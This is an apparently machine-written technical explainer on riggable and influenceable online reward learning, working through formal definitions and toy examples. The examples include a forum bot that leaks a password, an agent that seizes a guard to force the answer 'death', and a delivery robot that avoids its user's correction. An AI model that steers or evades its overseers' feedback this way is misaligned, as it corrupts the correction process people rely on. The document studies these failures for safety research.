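# Rigging and Influencing Online Reward Learning in Toy Settings

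## The problem, and how to write down a reward-learning process

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. Traditionally, a programmer writes this function in advance, but in many newer designs the agent has to learn it, usually from a person's demonstrations, ratings or answers to its questions. In online reward learning, the agent learns the reward function and acts to maximise it at the same time, within one run. The characteristic problem is that an agent able to affect what it learns may do best by steering the learning process towards a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a mathematical form. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford University's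 Future of Humanity Institute, and his three co-authors at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

Armstrong's simplest illustration is a bot that guards the private sections of an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. It doesn't know in advance which users have that right, but it can treat a correct password as evidence. Suppose the designers then allow the bot to send users one fixed message asking for the password. This is an improvement, because users who know the password will type it and the others can't. The bot learns more about who has a right to enter, so it earns more reward.

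Now suppose the designers let the bot send any message. The bot then gets the most reward by telling every user the password. Every user types it back, and the bot admits them all and collects its reward each time.

We can draw this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the earlier version, an arrow runs from the user's right to enter to the user's knowledge of the password, from there to what the user types, and from there to the bot's verdict. The bot's request has an arrow into the typing, but nothing the bot does has an arrow into the user's knowledge, which is what the bot is trying to find out about. Free messaging adds that arrow. The password was always a poor stand-in for the right to enter, but it worked well enough while the bot could send only its one fixed request. It failed when the bot gained an ability that would look like a routine upgrade on a list of new features.

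### Why designers let agents learn the reward

The main reason to learn a reward function despite this danger is that writing one by hand is very hard. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to designing the scoring system of a game. The designer starts with a simple proxy, the agent finds a behaviour that scores well but is not at all what the designer intended, the designer adds a clause to the rule, and the cycle repeats. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty to the user, who often understands the task only implicitly and can recognise a good result without being able to state what makes it good. They propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then optimising it by reinforcement learning.

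In an older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead observes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In the early to mid 2010s, this was one of the techniques people expected to use to align AI with human wishes, according to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*.

The forum bot's problem mostly doesn't arise if learning and acting happen in separate phases. The agent starts to act only after the expert has demonstrated and the algorithm has settled on a reward function, so its actions cannot influence what is learned. But there are good reasons to mix the two phases. The plainest, given in an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, is that we would like AI systems to ask their users when they are uncertain, and an agent that learns from the answers is necessarily learning while it acts. In other applications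 a separate learning phase is not available. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) considers a network defender who must work out an attacker's goal while fending off the attack, and notes that existing inverse reinforcement learning frameworks keep the learner a passive observer.

Interaction also improves learning. Several different reward functions can usually explain the same observed behaviour, so passive observation generally can't identify a unique one. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) shows that an interactive learner can, provided it has enough power to affect what happens next. In the paper's experiments, a learner that intelligently probed the other agent's responses estimated the reward function more accurately. The other agent's true reward is fixed in that setting, so probing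 can only uncover it. When the reward is defined by whatever the person ends up saying, a learner that can affect the person's situation can also change the reward. Armstrong and colleagues grant that a person in the loop is valuable, since the person can correct a badly specified reward as the agent discovers exploits. But they worry that once the agent learns and maximises the reward at the same time, "the human's feedback is now an optimisation target".

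Reward learning can also fail in a cruder way, without manipulation. Arbital describes a robot that has to deliver an item and assigns 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and 40% to the user wanting it at the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot maximises its current best guess about the reward function, so it heads for the user's home. One route there passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going the wrong way, the user will say so and the robot will obey.

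We would want the robot to take that route. But its current guess is that home is correct, and passing the restaurant gives it a 40% chance of ending up at the office, which scores 0 under that guess. The robot therefore values going past the user at 0.6 and avoiding the user at 1, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in reward on a detour to avoid hearing the correction. This robot avoids honest feedback, unlike the forum bot, which sought out feedback and corrupted it. The robot's mistake is to judge its future actions by a reward function it may have abandoned by then, and there is a known way to fix that.

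### From value learning to the 2020 paper

The repair comes from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which proposed an alternative to reinforcement learning for extremely capable agents because Dewey expected their pursuit of reward to conflict with human goals. The paper defines "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function (a scoring rule much like a reward function) as long as their designers say what counts as evidence about it. Such an agent holds a probability for each candidate function and, when it compares possible futures, scores each one by the functions it would find probable *in that future*. This solves the delivery robot's problem but not the forum bot's, because the forum bot's designers did say what counted as evidence, and the bot manufactured it.

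*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that learning values differs from learning facts because an agent that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others. Starting the agent with no values wouldn't help, since it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. An agent that learns while carrying out tasks also has many chances to influence the result. It could choose whom to ask, ask when the respondent is tired, or use ambiguous wording or leading questions. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem, in which people react quite differently to two formally similar ways of sacrificing one person to save others. An agent that must generalise from simple examples could pick the ones that lead to the conclusion it wants. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel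 and supply the answers itself.

In 2016 Armstrong and Leike brought the question to machine-learning researchers with a workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, summarised it as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns about the reward function while maximising the reward, with some ways to weaken the incentive to manipulate. Armstrong then worked with Leike and Orseau on a general formalism. In a forum post, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, he explained that he was recasting the problem in the language of reinforcement learning because he planned to present it at that field's conferences. The notation below therefore uses rewards and policies, though the ideas began with utility functions.

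### The formal pieces

Armstrong and colleagues develop their definitions using one small example. A child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor decides by asking a parent. Either parent will give a definite answer, which permanently sets the child's goal. The banker's reward is easy to earn and the doctor's is hard, so a child with the banker's goal will collect 10 and a child with the doctor's goal will collect 1. These numbers measure how much reward the child can get under each goal, not which career is right.

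**Actions and observations.** The agent picks each action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. The child's actions are M (ask the mother) and F (ask the father), and its observations are B ("banker") and D ("doctor").

**Histories.** A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. Every episode lasts a fixed number of rounds, n, and the history is complete after round n. The child's episode has one round, so the four complete histories are MB, MD, FB and FD.

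**Policies.** A policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. "Ask the mother" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin and ask the father if it lands heads".

**Environments.** An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each next observation, given the whole history so far and the action just taken. The child considers four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might have ready. The first letter of each environment's label stands for the mother's answer.

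| Environment | Mother's answer | Father's answer | Child's reward function after asking the mother | Child's reward function after asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | banker | banker | banker | banker |
| μ_BD | banker | doctor | banker | doctor |
| μ_DB | doctor | banker | doctor | banker |
| μ_DD | doctor | doctor | doctor | doctor |

The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its prior, ξ, gives each environment a probability, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in. A child that asks the mother and hears "banker" can rule out μ_DB and μ_DD. Each parent's answer is fixed before the child asks, so these environments leave out leading questions and the effect of a parent being tired. The child can influence the answer it hears only by choosing whom to ask.

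Policy and environment together determine how likely each history is. One multiplies, round by round, the probability that the policy picks the action by the probability that the environment returns the observation:

P(h | π, μ) = P(a₁ | π) · P(o₁ | a₁, μ) · P(a₂ | a₁o₁, π) · P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂, μ) · …

When the environment is unknown, the agent averages this over the prior, which gives P(h | π, ξ).

**Reward functions.** A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. Rewards given at each step are a special case, since they can be added up over the history. The child has two candidate reward functions. R_B assigns 10 to each of the four histories, and R_D assigns 1 to each. The example leaves out the career itself and gives the child the reward it would go on to earn.

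A **reward-learning process**, written ρ, assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R given a complete history h. For the child, ρ gives R_B probability 1 after MB or FB, and R_D probability 1 after MD or FD. These four cases define ρ completely, and nothing in them represents the respect for the parents' judgement that consulting them suggests.

The definition is deliberately loose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the 2020 paper, imagines an AI that is supposed to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. One of its options is to write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and treat what is written there as the truth. Nobody would call that learning, but it is a rule from histories to reward functions, so it counts as a ρ. The post defends the loose definition by arguing that observable facts alone never settle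 what anyone prefers, so somebody has to specify a rule for getting from facts to preferences. ρ is that rule, whether good or bad, and a definition that admitted only good rules would leave nothing to test.

The history must be complete because, halfway through an episode, the probability that the agent will finish with R_B may depend on what it does next, so there is no fact about what it has learned so far. The probabilities extend naturally to unfinished histories only if they do not depend on the agent's later choices. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, including ρ. The agent can therefore steer the learning process, because it can work out in advance what each course of action would teach it.

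### What the agent maximises

After a complete history the agent may still be unsure between several reward functions. Their probability-weighted average is the *expected reward function*:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

This average is itself a function, since reward functions can be scaled and added like numbers. If the child ended up undecided, with probability one half on each goal, its expected reward function would be ½R_B + ½R_D, which gives 5.5 to every history. Armstrong and colleagues judge a process by two properties, both of which concern what determines the expected reward function. A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average, over possible histories, of the expected reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward depends only on which environment the agent is in.

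The agent itself maximises a single number, the value of its policy:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The formula scores each complete history by the reward the agent would have learned by the end of it, then averages these scores, weighting each by the history's probability under the policy. The history h appears three times because it has a probability, provides evidence about the reward, and is the thing being scored.

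The middle term is the one that is easy to get wrong. Armstrong's 2015 paper shows how with a thought experiment he calls Cake or Death, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two views of morality, one on which cakes are good and one on which deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, each worth 1 on the view that favours it, and before acting it can ask which view is correct. Suppose it weighs the two views by the evidence it has *now*, fifty-fifty, even when it imagines futures in which it has already had an answer:

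- If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which score ½ × 3 = 1.5.
- If it asks and hears "cake", it bakes one cake, which scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. If it hears "death", it causes three deaths, which score 1.5. The average is 1.

So the agent prefers not to ask. It makes the same mistake as the delivery robot. It assumes that its later self will act on the answer, but scores those actions using the beliefs it had before hearing the answer. With the formula above, the cake baked after hearing "cake" scores 1 and the deaths after hearing "death" score 3. Asking is then worth 2 and not asking 1.5, so the agent asks. The delivery robot also chooses better, since passing the restaurant is now worth 1 and avoiding it 0.6. Arbital stresses that this fix depends on conditioning on all of the agent's interactions, including future ones. Conditioning only on past observations gives the naive procedure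 again.

Scoring each future by the reward function that will then be in force makes the agent willing to accept a correction, but just as willing to arrange a convenient one. The forum bot that hands out the password is maximising V correctly. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's proposal, offers a quick check for designs in which people supply the updates: would pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains have positive expected value for the AI? If so, the design has a problem, however harmless the task. The post also objects, fairly, that agents of this kind are computationally unrealistic. The sum runs over every possible complete history, which is manageable in the child example, with its four histories, but infeasible for anything like a real assistant. The formula is best read as an ideal that practical systems approximate.

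For any given history, the inner sum Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h) is a number, so the sum is itself an ordinary reward function. For the child, it gives 10 to MB and FB and 1 to MD and FD. An agent that "learns its career from its parents" therefore makes the same choices as one that gets ten points for hearing the word "banker" and one point for hearing "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues add that one cannot tell from this combined reward function whether the underlying process is riggable. Watching the agent or reading off its effective payoffs will not reveal whether it is learning or steering, so one has to examine ρ and the prior.

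### Choices left to the designer

The example looks too simple to contain any design decisions. It contains at least three, and each could have gone another way.

One choice is whose answer counts. Here the first answer settles the child's goal, whichever parent gives it, but a designer could instead count only the mother's answer. The two rules give the same result when the parents agree, but they can give different results when the parents may disagree. For example, in the history FD, the child asks the father and hears "doctor". Under the first-answer rule, the child's goal is now certainly R_D. Under the mother's-answer rule, the father's answer is only evidence of what the mother would say, which is strong if the parents always agree and worthless if their opinions are unrelated.

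We must also decide what ρ should return if the child asks nobody. In the one-round version the child can only ask, so this cannot happen. In a larger version the child can also go straight for the banker's money, so ρ has to cover histories that contain no question. Armstrong and colleagues choose what they call the most obvious default, probability one half for each goal. Under this default, a child who takes the money without asking scores ½ × 10 = 5, minus the penalty for getting there. If ρ gave such histories a reward of zero, the same behavior would earn nothing. Any default, even one that sounds neutral, can affect whether the child asks, because the child will compare the reward it expects without asking with the reward it expects after asking.

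The child's choice also depends on its prior, ξ. Let p be the probability, under ξ, that the mother would answer "banker", and q the same probability for the father. Asking the mother is worth 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p, and asking the father is worth 1 + 9q, so the child will ask whichever parent it thinks is more likely to say "banker". ρ doesn't specify this preference, which comes entirely from the child's beliefs. The designer writes ρ, but *Learning and manipulating learning* points out that neither the programmer nor the AI knows the environment, and the AI has only its prior over the possibilities. A designer who has checked ρ against one set of beliefs has not checked it against others, and the child's beliefs keep changing as it gets to know its parents.

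Different priors over the four environments can give the same p and q. The child might be sure that its parents agree but have no idea on what, so that μ_BB and μ_DD each have probability one half. Or it might think their answers are unrelated, so that all four environments have probability one quarter. In both cases p and q are one half, and asking either parent is worth exactly 5.5. But in the first case the child can infer what the other parent would have said from one parent's answer, while in the second it learns nothing about the other parent's answer.

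## Testing whether the agent can push its learned reward in a chosen direction

In the career example, the mother would answer "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q. If p and q are equal, the child ends up on average with the same mixture of the two goals whichever parent it asks, but if they differ, it can change that average mixture by choosing whom to ask. The test for riggability makes the same comparison for any learning process.

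### The test

Take a partial history h, and suppose the agent follows policy π from there on. Armstrong and colleagues average the expected reward functions it might end up with:

Σ P(h′ | h, π, ξ) · e(h′), summed over the complete histories h′ that continue h

The result is a weighted average of reward functions, so it is itself a reward function. The process ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ if, at every partial history the agent could reach, all policies give the same average. Otherwise, ρ is riggable for ξ.

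We only need to check deterministic policies, which pick a single action at each history, even though there are infinitely many policies that choose actions at random. A randomized policy has the same effect as picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and then following it. Its average learned reward is therefore a weighted average of the deterministic policies' averages, so if those are all equal, it equals them too.

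We can save more work by starting at the end. After a complete history the agent has nothing left to choose, so the test cannot fail there. One round earlier only the last action is open, and we check whether every action gives the same average. If so, that common average is the expected reward function e(h) for the shorter history, and we move back another round. At each step the check is that, for every action a,

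e(h) = Σ_o P(o | h, a, ξ) · e(h a o)

An episode of two rounds, with two actions and two observations, has five partial histories to check (the empty one and four of length one) and ten averages to compute. A process that passes the check has a well-defined expected reward function halfway through an episode, which a general ρ lacks.

Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game changes, but its expected value after the next bet equals its current value. A rational agent's beliefs have the same property, called conservation of expected evidence. If someone thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, checking a forecast may move their estimate to 90% or 20%. The possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must still average 70%, because someone who expects the forecast to raise their estimate on average should already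 have a higher one.

For a reward-learning process, this condition must hold for every policy. Any ρ satisfies it for a single fixed policy, because we can define the agent's present expectation as the average of its later expectations under that policy. A riggable process fails the condition because different policies require different present expectations.

The parent example fails this test. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so that ξ puts all its probability on μ_BD. Only the empty history needs checking. If the child asks the mother, the history will be MB and the average is R_B. If it asks the father, the history will be FD and the average is R_D. As Armstrong and colleagues put it, this isn't really learning, because the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

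For any other prior, asking the mother gives pR_B + (1 − p)R_D and asking the father gives qR_B + (1 − q)R_D. The difference is (p − q)(R_B − R_D), so the one-round process passes exactly when p equals q. It passes for both earlier priors where p and q are one half, though the child still has a subtler kind of influence under the prior with unrelated answers.

An unriggable learning process can become riggable when the agent gains a new source of information. Suppose the parents' answers are still unrelated under the prior, but the child can use an earlier round to listen to a neighbour who knows what both parents would say. The neighbour's gossip doesn't count as an answer under ρ. A child who asks the mother straight away still gets ½R_B + ½R_D on average. A child who listens first, and then asks a parent who will say "banker" if there is one, gets R_B in three environments out of four,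 for an average of ¾R_B + ¼R_D. The process is now riggable, even though ρ, the parents and the child's initial beliefs about them are unchanged.

### Coins and guards

*Learning and manipulating learning* applies the test to cases where the description of a process is a poor guide to the result. In one, somebody has tossed a coin and left it on a rock. The agent's reward function will be R_H if the coin shows heads at the end and R_T if tails. The agent initially assigns each reward function probability one half and updates on its last look at the coin.

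If the agent looks, it becomes certain of R_H half the time and certain of R_T the other half, so its learned reward averages ½R_H + ½R_T. If it doesn't look, it stays undecided and the average is the same, so looking passes the test. Looking does change the variance of the agent's final probability for heads, which is 1/4 if it looks and 0 if it doesn't. It also changes the agent's remaining uncertainty, which is zero after looking and at its maximum after not looking. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), likened unriggability to a zero average treatment effect, like that of a drug that helps some patients and harms others equally.

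If the agent can turn the coin over, it can choose whether the average is R_H or R_T, so the process fails the test. The learning rule is the same as before, since the agent still starts at fifty-fifty and then believes the last thing it saw. A designer who checked only that the agent has a prior and a rule for updating it would not notice any difference.

In the other two cases, the AI again has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. This time it can ask one of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth.

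Under the random-guard rule, the AI immediately asks one guard, chosen at random, and takes the answer as true. This rule passes the test. Suppose the guard says "cake". The AI can rule out two possibilities, that it is talking to the truth-teller and humans prefer death, and that it is talking to the liar and humans prefer cake. It has therefore learned a fact about the world, though one that combines which guard it asked with what humans prefer. Because it asks immediately, it has no time to find out what each guard would say or to pressure either of them.

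But the AI has learned nothing about what humans prefer. The two guards always give opposite answers, so a guard picked at random says "cake" half the time whichever option humans prefer. The process passes the test because the AI can't push the answer toward either option, and the test doesn't check whether the answer is informative.

Under the careful rule, the AI first works out which guard tells the truth and, once it is sure, asks that guard and takes the answer as true. This looks much more like learning, and it fails. Suppose "sure" means 99% confident. The AI is already 98% confident that the red guard is the truth-teller, and it expects the red guard to say "cake". Suppose too that the choice is again between one cake and three deaths, and that ρ stays at fifty-fifty if the AI never asks. The AI then has at least three policies to compare:

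- It can gather the last bit of evidence and ask. It will almost certainly hear "cake", and baking a cake is worth 1.
- It can walk away at 98%. It is still undecided, and causing three deaths is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5.
- It can take control of the red guard, force him to answer "death", and only then finish its enquiries. This is worth 3.

The three policies lead to different expected reward functions, so the process is riggable. The threshold causes this. What the AI knows about the guards doesn't affect its reward function until its confidence reaches 99%, and the AI decides when that happens, so it can arrange the answer beforehand. A designer would probably add such a threshold to stop the AI from acting on a liar's word.

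### Cake or death, and the older word "bias"

Walking away from the guards is the older of these failures. The Cake or Death agent became willing to ask once each future was scored by the reward function the agent would have in that future. *Cake, or death!*, an early forum post, shows that this fix is not enough. Suppose the agent is still undecided between cake and death, but has worked out that the programmer would answer "cake" if asked. Asking is now worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent stays undecided and causes three deaths, so it doesn't ask.

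The post attributes this to a rule under which the agent's beliefs about what is right change when it gets an answer but not when it knows what the answer would be. As a remedy, it proposes "conservation of expected correctness", which requires that no action predictably change the probability that a given utility function is correct. A follow-up, *Value learning ultra-sophisticated cake or death*, explains that once the agent knows a human would say "cake", it should already value cake. Deaths are then worth 0 to it and a cake is worth 1 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

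A reader of the original post objected that the puzzle seemed incoherent. If the agent knows that the programmer will say "cake", then it knows it is in the world where cake is right, so how can it still be undecided? It can be undecided because, if it never asks, the programmer never answers, and a rule that depends only on what has occurred has no answer to use. The objector had been thinking of a possible world as something that determines what would happen under each action the agent might take, and conceded that the problem seems to go away on that reading. The environments μ_BB to μ_DD are worlds in this sense, but ρ takes a history as its input, and a history records only what did happen.

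Other posts from this period vary who controls the answer. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the world contains 100 people named Harry, who will all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who will say "death". Death is easier to maximise, so an agent that can choose whom to ask will ask Gertrude. Even if it must ask someone at random, it can still influence the answer, because it is also in charge of raising the next 1,000 people and can make any proportion of them Gertrudes. If it makes all of them Gertrudes, the chance of hearing "death" rises from 1 in 101 to 1,001 in 1,101, or about 91%.

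A similar problem arises with the delivery robot that avoided its user to prevent correction. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a comment on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), supposes that the robot has had the standard fix and that going to the office takes more energy. CIRL is a design in which a machine helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. If home delivery becomes correct because the user says "home delivery", the robot will force the user to say it if it can.

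These older discussions use the word "bias" where the 2020 paper uses "rigging". *Rigged reward learning* explains in a note that "bias" already had too many other meanings. In its example, a household robot has a switch that tells it whether to tidy or cook. Cooking earns more reward, so the robot sets the switch to "cook". The two definitions are nearly the same, but the older one requires the *probability of each reward function* to have the same expectation under every policy, while the 2020 one requires this only of the average reward function. The 2020 condition is therefore easier to meet.

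The same post also distinguishes whether an agent can push the learning process from whether it would gain by doing so. It plots the highest expected reward the agent could get without learning anything more against the probability it gives to one of two reward functions. For the agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, let x be the probability that the reward function for deaths is correct. Acting on its current beliefs, the agent expects the larger of 1 − x and 3x, which is 1.5 when x = 0.5. If it could learn the truth for free, it would expect (1 − x) + 3x, which is 2 at the same point. The difference of 0.5 is its incentive to learn. It would do best at x = 1, where it gets 3, so it also has an incentive to rig. If the two careers in the parent example both paid 10, the plot would be a horizontal line, and the child would have neither incentive, even if it could choose its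 goal freely.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested leaving the process riggable but removing the agent's incentive to rig it. The agent would choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result. The commenter thought this would also avoid the problem in Armstrong and Leike's 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and that such an agent "could be a biased learning process, and be safe anyway". The reply was that the current estimate depends on what the agent has already done.

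The suggestion is partly right, because an agent that plans as if its current estimate were permanent has no reason to arrange a more convenient one. But if the agent foresees that its estimate will change and still scores the future by the present one, it will avoid its user, like the delivery robot. So the commenter's agent is safe only while it doesn't anticipate its own learning. Even then, it could push the process by accident, because the answers depend on its actions.

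### What an agent will pay to rig

An agent that rigs its reward function may also give up reward that it could have had for certain. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and gets a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is correct.

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother (learn R_B) | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father (learn R_D) | 10 | 1 |

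Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 it gets by asking her and becoming a banker with the 1 it gets by asking the father and becoming a doctor. It would still ask her at any penalty below 9.

*Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example with the same structure in abstract symbols, and a commenter there illustrated it with a story. The designers want a cautious agent, so they make asking a person's permission always score 2 more than going ahead without it. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it gives them the heroin without asking, it sees their ecstasy and learns that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the agent gets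 5 by not asking and 1 by asking, so it doesn't ask. The bonus for asking doesn't change the agent's choice, because it is the same under both reward functions and the agent is choosing between reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues define this behaviour strictly. The *image* of ρ is the set of reward functions that ρ might ever give some probability to. A policy π′ *sacrifices reward with certainty* to a policy π at a history h if, for every reward function in the image, every complete history that π could lead to from h scores higher than every complete history that π′ could lead to. In other words, the worst result of π beats the best result of π′, whichever reward function is correct.

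The definition refers to results that are certain because a policy can be sensible even if it does worse on average under every reward function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that is undecided between two equally likely reward functions. It can do nothing, which scores 0 under both, or it can find out which is correct and maximise that one, which scores 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. The second policy's average score under each function is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. But the agent should still investigate, because it then always scores 1 under the correct function.

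### When optimal agents sacrifice reward

Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper shows that if ρ is unriggable, then a policy that maximises the agent's value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy. The proof is by contradiction, and starts by assuming that the best policy, π*, does sacrifice reward to some policy π at a history h.

For each reward function R in the image, every result of π then scores higher than every result of π*, so we can choose a threshold g(R) between the two sets of scores. We extend the thresholds to mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions gets the average of their thresholds. Under the mixture, the results of π still score above the threshold and those of π* score below it.

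From h onwards, then, the value of π is greater than the average threshold of the reward functions it leads to, which equals the threshold of their average. The value of π* is less than the threshold of the average reward function it leads to. Because ρ is unriggable, the two policies have the same average reward function and therefore the same threshold. So π is worth more than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was best.

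This proof assumes without proof that a mixture has only one threshold, but if two different mixtures of candidates are the same function, their thresholds may differ. The proposition then fails in the following case. The agent takes action x or action y, a fair coin lands heads or tails, and the action and the coin flip together determine which of four reward functions the agent learns.

| Reward function | When the agent learns it | x, heads | x, tails | y, heads | y, tails |
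|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | after x, heads | 10 | −10 | 11 | 11 |
| R₂ | after x, tails | −10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| R₃ | after y, heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| R₄ | after y, tails | 0 | 0 | 21 | 1 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ equals the average of R₃ and R₄, since both averages are 0 after x and 11 after y. So the process is unriggable by the 2020 definition. In every row, both scores for y are higher than both scores for x. Yet the agent gets 10 by choosing x and 1 by choosing y, so it chooses x and sacrifices reward with certainty.

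The older definition covers this case, because x gives R₁ probability one half and y gives it probability zero. The proof works under that definition, since each reward function keeps its own threshold and mixtures don't need one. The proof also works under the 2020 definition if different mixtures of the candidates never coincide. This is always true when there are only two candidates, as in the parent, coin and guard examples.

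In Theorem 7, Armstrong and colleagues prove that ρ is riggable if and only if some *affine relabelling* makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that respects mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions is replaced by the half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The same histories still lead to the same labels with the same probabilities, and only the scores behind the labels change.

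One direction follows from Proposition 6, with the same caveat about mixtures. Relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so no relabelling of it can lead to a sacrifice.

In the other direction, suppose that ρ is riggable, and consider the longest reachable history at which the test fails. Two deterministic policies give different averages there. Their next actions, a and a′, must differ, because if they were the same, the test would also fail at some longer history. After either action, nothing the agent does later can affect the average, so each action has its own fixed average reward function.

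We now relabel so that only the choice between a and a′ matters, and a′ scores exactly 1 more than a under every reward function. We can still choose the score each function gives to a, so we make the average function belonging to a score a at 1, and the average function belonging to a′ score a′ at 0. Histories that involve neither action get 0. The agent's best policy is therefore to try to reach this history and take a, though a′ is better by 1 under every relabelled reward function.

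We can do this for a child who is only slightly able to rig its career, thinking the mother 60% likely to say "banker" and the father 50%:

| | Relabelled R_B | Relabelled R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | −11 |
| Ask the father | 10 | −10 |

Asking the mother is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1, and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. So the child asks the mother and loses 1 by doing so, whichever career it ends up with.

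The theorem does not imply that the agent will sacrifice anything under the *original* rewards. In the parent example without a penalty, each reward function gives every history the same score, so the child loses nothing under either function by asking the mother. The relabelled rewards can also be very different from the ones the designers intended. In the 60–50 case, they had to be 20 points apart to make the child give up one point. If the parents' probabilities were 51% and 50%, the same construction would put them 200 points apart.

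With its original rewards, which differ by 9, the 60–50 child would give up at most 0.9 reward to ask the mother. In general, when two candidate reward functions each give a fixed amount, the most reward an agent will give up is the shift in probability it can cause, multiplied by the difference between those amounts. The designers can estimate the shift from ρ and the prior. The difference in reward is harder to estimate because it depends on how well the agent can do under each reward function, which changes as the agent becomes more capable.

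## Testing whether the learned reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control

A child who is sure that its parents agree about its career and a child who thinks their answers are unrelated both pass the riggability test, although only the second child's choice of which parent to ask may decide its career. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a stricter condition, that the learned reward must depend only on facts about the environment.

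### The definition

The rule ρ takes as input a history that includes the agent's actions, so those actions help determine the reward function the agent learns. The 2020 paper removes this dependence by introducing another kind of rule, η, that takes an environment as input. For each environment μ, η assigns a probability P(R | η, μ) to each reward function R. The agent can't change which environment it is in, so it can't change what η returns.

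Combining η with the agent's updated beliefs about its environment gives a rule that works on histories:

P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The process ρ is *uninfluenceable* for the prior ξ if, for some η, this formula gives the same probabilities as ρ for every reward function and every complete history that could occur. Otherwise, ρ is influenceable.

To run the test, we look for an η whose unknown probabilities P(R | η, μ) satisfy a set of linear equations, one for each combination of history and reward function. With finitely many environments and candidate reward functions, a standard linear-programming routine will either find an η or show that none exists. The parent example is small enough to solve by hand.

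The answer can depend on how we describe the environment. Suppose the mother will toss a coin when asked and say "banker" if it lands heads. If we describe her as a single random environment, the child's beliefs about the environment never change, so no η can reproduce a process that goes to R_B after one answer and R_D after the other. If we describe her as two environments, one for each way the coin will land, some η can. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that we can always use the second kind of description. Over any fixed number of turns, every POMDP (a standard model of an agent that sees only part of the state of its world) matches a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty is about the starting state. Several matching versions may exist, but a process that depends only on the starting state in one of them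 does so in all of them.

Armstrong's general construction turns his example, which has five states and two actions, into a deterministic environment with 488,281,250 states. A deterministic version made by hand for the same example needs only eight states.

### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's probability for a reward function is a weighted average over environments, and the weights are its beliefs about which environment it is in. These are ordinary beliefs about facts, so they obey conservation of expected evidence whatever policy the agent follows from a history h. Therefore

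Σ P(h′ | h, π, ξ) · P(R | h′, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), where the left side sums over the complete histories h′ that continue h

The policy π appears only on the left, so every policy gives the same result, and the process is unriggable.

This holds for each reward function separately, which is the older and stricter form of the condition. The agent in the previous section that chose action x, and did worse under all four of its reward functions, therefore can't have had an uninfluenceable process. We can also see this by rewriting the agent's value:

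V(π) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) · Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · Σ_R P(R | η, μ) · R(h)

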